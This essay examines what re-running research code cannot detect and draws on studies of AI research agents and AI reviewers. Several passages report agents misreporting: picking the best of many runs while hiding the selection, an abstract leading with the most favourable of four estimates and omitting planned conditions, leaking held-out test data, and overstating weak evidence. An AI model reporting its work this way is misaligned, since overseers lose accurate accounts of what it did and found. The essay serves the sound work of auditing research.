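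The five reviews contained 40 findings, and the most important ones concerned interpretation rather than execution. The research agent accepted 29 in full and 11 in part. An AI model made all these judgments, and no person had yet evaluated the papers, so they could be too harsh or too lenient. But some faults hardly depend on the reviewer's judgment, such as an abstract that leads with the largest of four estimates.

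### Fabricated or altered data

A re-run can't test whether anyone took the measurements, because it starts from the recorded data. If someone types invented measurements into a spreadsheet, a script will compute the same average from them every time. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a faculty member at a leading research university who lost their job over manipulated behavioral data. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites another case, which the research blog Data Colada reported in 2021, and classes fabrication as a failure of replicability in the National Academies' sense, which involves new data.

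Researchers can sometimes get new data without running a new experiment. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, by Brodeur and colleagues, describes a project in which some teams added a more recent wave of the same survey or used an alternative source. In those tests, 87% of the originally significant estimates held up. When a newer wave exists, this takes only a download and some data cleaning, but nobody can collect new data on a past election.

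An evaluator can compare the hypothetical agent's copy of a public dataset with a fresh download in seconds. If the agent collected the data itself, she has no original to compare with and needs to collect at least a small sample herself.

### Bugs that run the same way twice

Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about 25% of the 110 papers they studied, although 85% of the papers were computationally reproducible. The error rate was 26% in economics and 16% in political science. The major errors included large numbers of duplicated observations, wrong labels on the main treatment variable, and a statistical model that differed from the one in the article.

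A successful re-run can preserve a bug, such as duplicated observations. Suppose a faulty merge duplicates every row of a dataset. The estimated effect stays the same, but the program counts twice as many observations, so the standard error shrinks by a factor of about √2. An effect that was 1.5 standard errors from zero becomes 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.12 standard errors away, which is past the usual 1.96 threshold for significance. Re-running the posted code repeats the faulty merge and returns the same significant result.

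About 27 of the 110 papers (25%) had errors, but that count may include some of the roughly 16 papers that didn't reproduce. Among the 94 or so that did reproduce, between 12% and 29% had errors. The low end assumes that all 16 of the other papers had errors, and the high end assumes that none did. Brodeur and colleagues think the 25% is probably an underestimate, since many replication packages lacked the raw data or the code that cleaned it. However, not every error affected a paper's conclusions.

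Bugs that produce welcome results may also go unnoticed for longer. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) tested whether people are more likely to find a coding error when it leads to an unexpected result. It concludes that coding errors may bias research findings as well as add noise. An author who gets the expected result has less reason to look for a mistake, and a successful re-run could reduce that reason further. *LLM-Assisted Replication* gives the example of Donohue and Levitt's influential 2001 paper, which linked legal abortion to lower crime. Seven years later, Foote and Goetz identified coding errors and questionable specification choices, and the estimated effect weakened.

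The most thorough check is to write the analysis again without seeing the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, AI agents did this for 48 social science papers whose published code does reproduce the results. Depending on the agent, 78–91% of the new coefficients had the same sign as the originals, while always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time. The largest group of mismatches arose because the papers' descriptions of their code were incomplete or wrong. One paper did not include the codes its data used for political parties, so one agent assumed that 100 stood for Democrats when the right code was 200.

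Rewriting a machine-learning experiment is harder still. The strongest agent in *RECLAIM* reproduced 41% of papers when it had the code, data and trained weights, but only 12% of the papers that came without code. The evaluator of the hypothetical agent would do better to rewrite only the scoring program, which is short and affects every number in the table. She could also run the original program on ten made-up answers, seven of them correct. If it reports anything other than 70%, it has a bug.

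### Leaks and faulty tests

If test questions leak into the training data, they inflate the score in both runs. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Atinafu and Cohen in which AI agents leaked held-out data when they had the opportunity.

A re-run can also miss a less obvious leak. One of Fujimura's studies compared ways of choosing training points for a map of small wetlands. Before the main experiment, a separate AI critic led the agent to treat the boundaries in the official wetland inventory as information close to the answer, because the study evaluated its maps against that inventory. The agent then added a comparison that chose training points from images alone. Without the critic, a re-run would have used the same boundaries and returned the same result.

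The evaluator can check whether test questions leaked into the training data by writing new ones after the training ends. Writing 1,000 questions at a minute each takes about 17 hours, or $500 at $30 an hour. A drop from 84 on the original questions to 75 on the new ones would suggest a leak, unless the baseline's score also fell, in which case the new questions may be harder. Searching the training data for the original questions is cheaper and worth doing first, but it can miss reworded copies.

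A thousand questions are too few to confirm the agent's claimed gain of 1.07 points, though. Suppose that on 10% of the questions, one model is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the gain is then about

√(0.10 / 1,000) = 0.01

or one percentage point, so the 95% margin is about two points either way. With 10,000 questions it would shrink to about 0.6 points, but writing them would cost $5,000.

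A test can also measure the wrong thing without any leak. Another of Fujimura's drafts was about how to re-sample farmland to estimate changes in Swiss crop diversity. The same database of farmers' declarations supplied both the true answers and the labels for the sampled locations, so a farmer's mistake would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The agent had switched to this database after the critic warned that a classified map would cause a similar problem. Changing 5% of the labels on one side only would show how much the result depends on perfect declarations. The final paper also reports that returning to the same locations gave smaller errors than choosing new ones, but that simply predicting no change gave smaller errors than either.

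Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesized dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified them. Repeating the analysis on the same measurements would have given the same identifications, whether or not they were correct.

Bai and colleagues built an AI reviewer, MechEvalAgent, that reads a project's report and runs its code. They used it to evaluate research in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network works from its internal parts, and found a faulty test in one project. The research agent's report gave a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent followed the written method and got 0.72. The discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, a limit missing from the report. Re-running that code should have returned 0.66 again without revealing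 the omission. The full dataset gave the better score, so the research agent probably hadn't chosen those 20 examples to improve its result.

A re-run can confirm a result even when the dataset was chosen arbitrarily. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of Agent Laboratory, an automated research system that had a list of candidate datasets. The system made an explicit choice in 945 runs, and a dataset's position in the list strongly influenced whether it was chosen. Re-running the finished experiment would use the same dataset, so it would not reveal this influence.

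### A favorable run chosen from many

The abstract of the wetland-mapping draft led with the largest of four estimates, each from a different split of the data. It also left out planned conditions that had given different results. If the four estimates differed only by chance, the largest would be about one standard deviation too high on average. Re-running all four splits would reproduce that estimate along with the others.

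Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarize a more extensive case that Owen studied in 2026. AI agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew about it. Once Owen removed the out-of-scope selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Suppose the invented agent's 200 runs tested 40 variants of its method on five seeds each. If none is better than the baseline, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, the chance that at least one does is

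1 − 0.975⁴⁰ = 64%

A successful re-run can confirm the winning variant's score without showing whether the variant won by luck. An evaluator who knew the total number of runs could judge how likely a lucky win was, and running the variant on new seeds would test for one.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, is an example of a full count of runs. Its public repository has one row for every run, a ledger for checking the paper's counts, and a command for reproducing each headline claim. The repository doesn't include the 43 GB of full logs, so outsiders have to trust that no run is missing.

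### Conclusions that the numbers don't support

The draft that the reviewer regenerated byte for byte had the most serious fault of Fujimura's five. The study asked whether satellite embeddings, which summarize images of a place as a list of numbers, help match wetlands with similar water conditions. As null controls, the agent shuffled the embeddings so they no longer matched their places, and tried other random seeds. These controls changed the result as much as the real embeddings did.

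Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim, but it didn't apply the rule when it wrote the abstract. The reviewer's re-run also reproduced the predictions of six control models exactly, so it confirmed the evidence against the claim as well as the evidence for it, but someone still had to compare the two. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established any improvement due to the embeddings.

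Bai and colleagues found similar gaps between results and conclusions. One research agent claimed that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly performs a task, but by the agent's own measure, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, switching off the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random parts of the network.

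In two of Fujimura's other drafts, the experiment's design largely determined the result. One tested a correction on satellite data that needed little correcting, so it was likely to find no effect. The other studied sets of 50 weather forecasts, and much of its result followed from the mathematics of averaging 50 forecasts. Running more seeds wouldn't help with either problem, so someone has to ask, preferably before the experiment, what other result it could give.

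A number can also be real but belong to a different experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for the number would have accepted 87–95% of these errors. If the hypothetical agent's 84.2 was its score on an easier test, a full re-run would produce 84.2 again, and an evaluator who only looked for that number would find it.

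The remedy is to trace each number to the command that produced it. An automatic checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues does some of this by comparing the words around a number with the labels in the result files. It certified 85 claims, less than a quarter of those it evaluated, and human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 were traceable. Many of the claims it didn't certify were traceable too, so a failure to certify isn't evidence of an error.

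### What the extra checks cost

Re-running the invented agent's six headline runs costs about $276, of which $240 is labor. The table gives rough additional costs at the same prices of $3 per GPU-hour and $30 per hour of labor. The labor times are guesses.

| Where the fault lies | Smallest check | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or altered data | Compare with the public original, or collect fresh data if there is none | Seconds, or about $500 for 1,000 new questions |
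| Bug in the analysis | Independent rewrite of the scoring program | 2 hours of labor ($60) |
| Test data in the training set | Both methods' scores on new questions | The same $500 |
| Test measures the wrong thing | Deliberately broken input, such as answer choices without the questions | 1 hour of labor ($30) and a few minutes of computing |
| Favorable run chosen from many | Count of all runs, then ten new seeds of each method | Almost nothing for the count if software logged every run, and 40 GPU-hours ($120) for the seeds |
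| Conclusion the number doesn't support | Null control that replaces the method's new ingredient with noise, on three seeds | 6 GPU-hours ($18) and 1 hour of labor ($30) |

Without the new questions, these checks would cost $258, roughly doubling the cost of the re-run. The broken-input check is especially good value. If a model still scores 80 when it sees only the answer choices, the test can't be measuring how well it understands the questions.

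Careful reading also takes time, but AI reviewers can do some of it quickly. Fujimura's reviewer took 20–73 minutes per draft, including the re-run. In the interpretability study, human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's.

The human reviewers found 87 problems in 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. Most of the 51 concerned code that failed to run or reproduce, or findings that didn't extend to new cases, so they shouldn't all count as faults hidden behind a successful re-run. Bai and colleagues also ran MechEvalAgent three times on each project and counted a failure if any run reported one, which tends to raise the count, and only one person reviewed each project. Still, the reviewers rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's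 evaluations above 4.7 out of 5.

The 20 problems that only people found are a reason to keep a human reader. In one, a research agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it applied to the whole task, but the value came from translation alone.

Deeper checks in social science take much longer than basic ones. The teams in Brodeur and colleagues' project spent an average of 13 days on each paper, including tests of alternative analyses. That is 104 hours at eight hours a day, while political science journals spent six to eight hours on a basic check. The standard deviation was 24 days, so some papers took far longer than average.

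### Do badges give false assurance?

*Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an objection to reproducibility requirements from Drummond, who supports open science but considers sharing source code unnecessary. He argues that requiring code will lead to papers being accepted on technically weak criteria. On this view, a "Results Reproduced" badge could make the problem worse, because readers may assume that someone has checked the conclusions.

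The coding errors support this worry, since they turned up in journals with sharing rules, most of which also have a data editor. More than 40% of the people who examined the packages for Brodeur and colleagues became more optimistic about their discipline, and only about 5% became more negative. Their optimism may well be justified, since 72% of significant estimates also survived alternative analyses. But they had read the code, and someone who sees only a badge has much less reason for confidence.

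Like the HotOS panel, Drummond doubts that fraud is a serious problem. But most of the faults above can happen by accident.

The usual reply to the false-assurance objection is that every deeper check depends on a successful re-run. This is true of checks that change part of an experiment. The evaluator can't try new seeds or a null control until the code works, and if she hasn't first recovered the original number, she won't know whether a different result comes from her change or from a broken installation. Running the code also seems to improve the review. MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers more than 80% of the time, but agreement averaged about 45% in versions that couldn't run the code or couldn't see it.

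Some checks don't require re-running the original code. A team that collects new data doesn't need it. Any attentive reader could question a conclusion that rests on −4.2%, and comparing the wetland draft with its plan was enough to find the missing conditions. If a committee spends all its time getting software to run, nobody may get around to reading the work this closely.

The badge is therefore most useful when the re-run is quick. Fujimura's reviewer could re-run a study and criticize its reasoning in an average of 39 minutes, partly because each package had a single command that regenerated everything. With almost no effort, a committee could also make its badge less misleading by printing a line beside it, such as "three seeds re-run, source data not checked, no null control".
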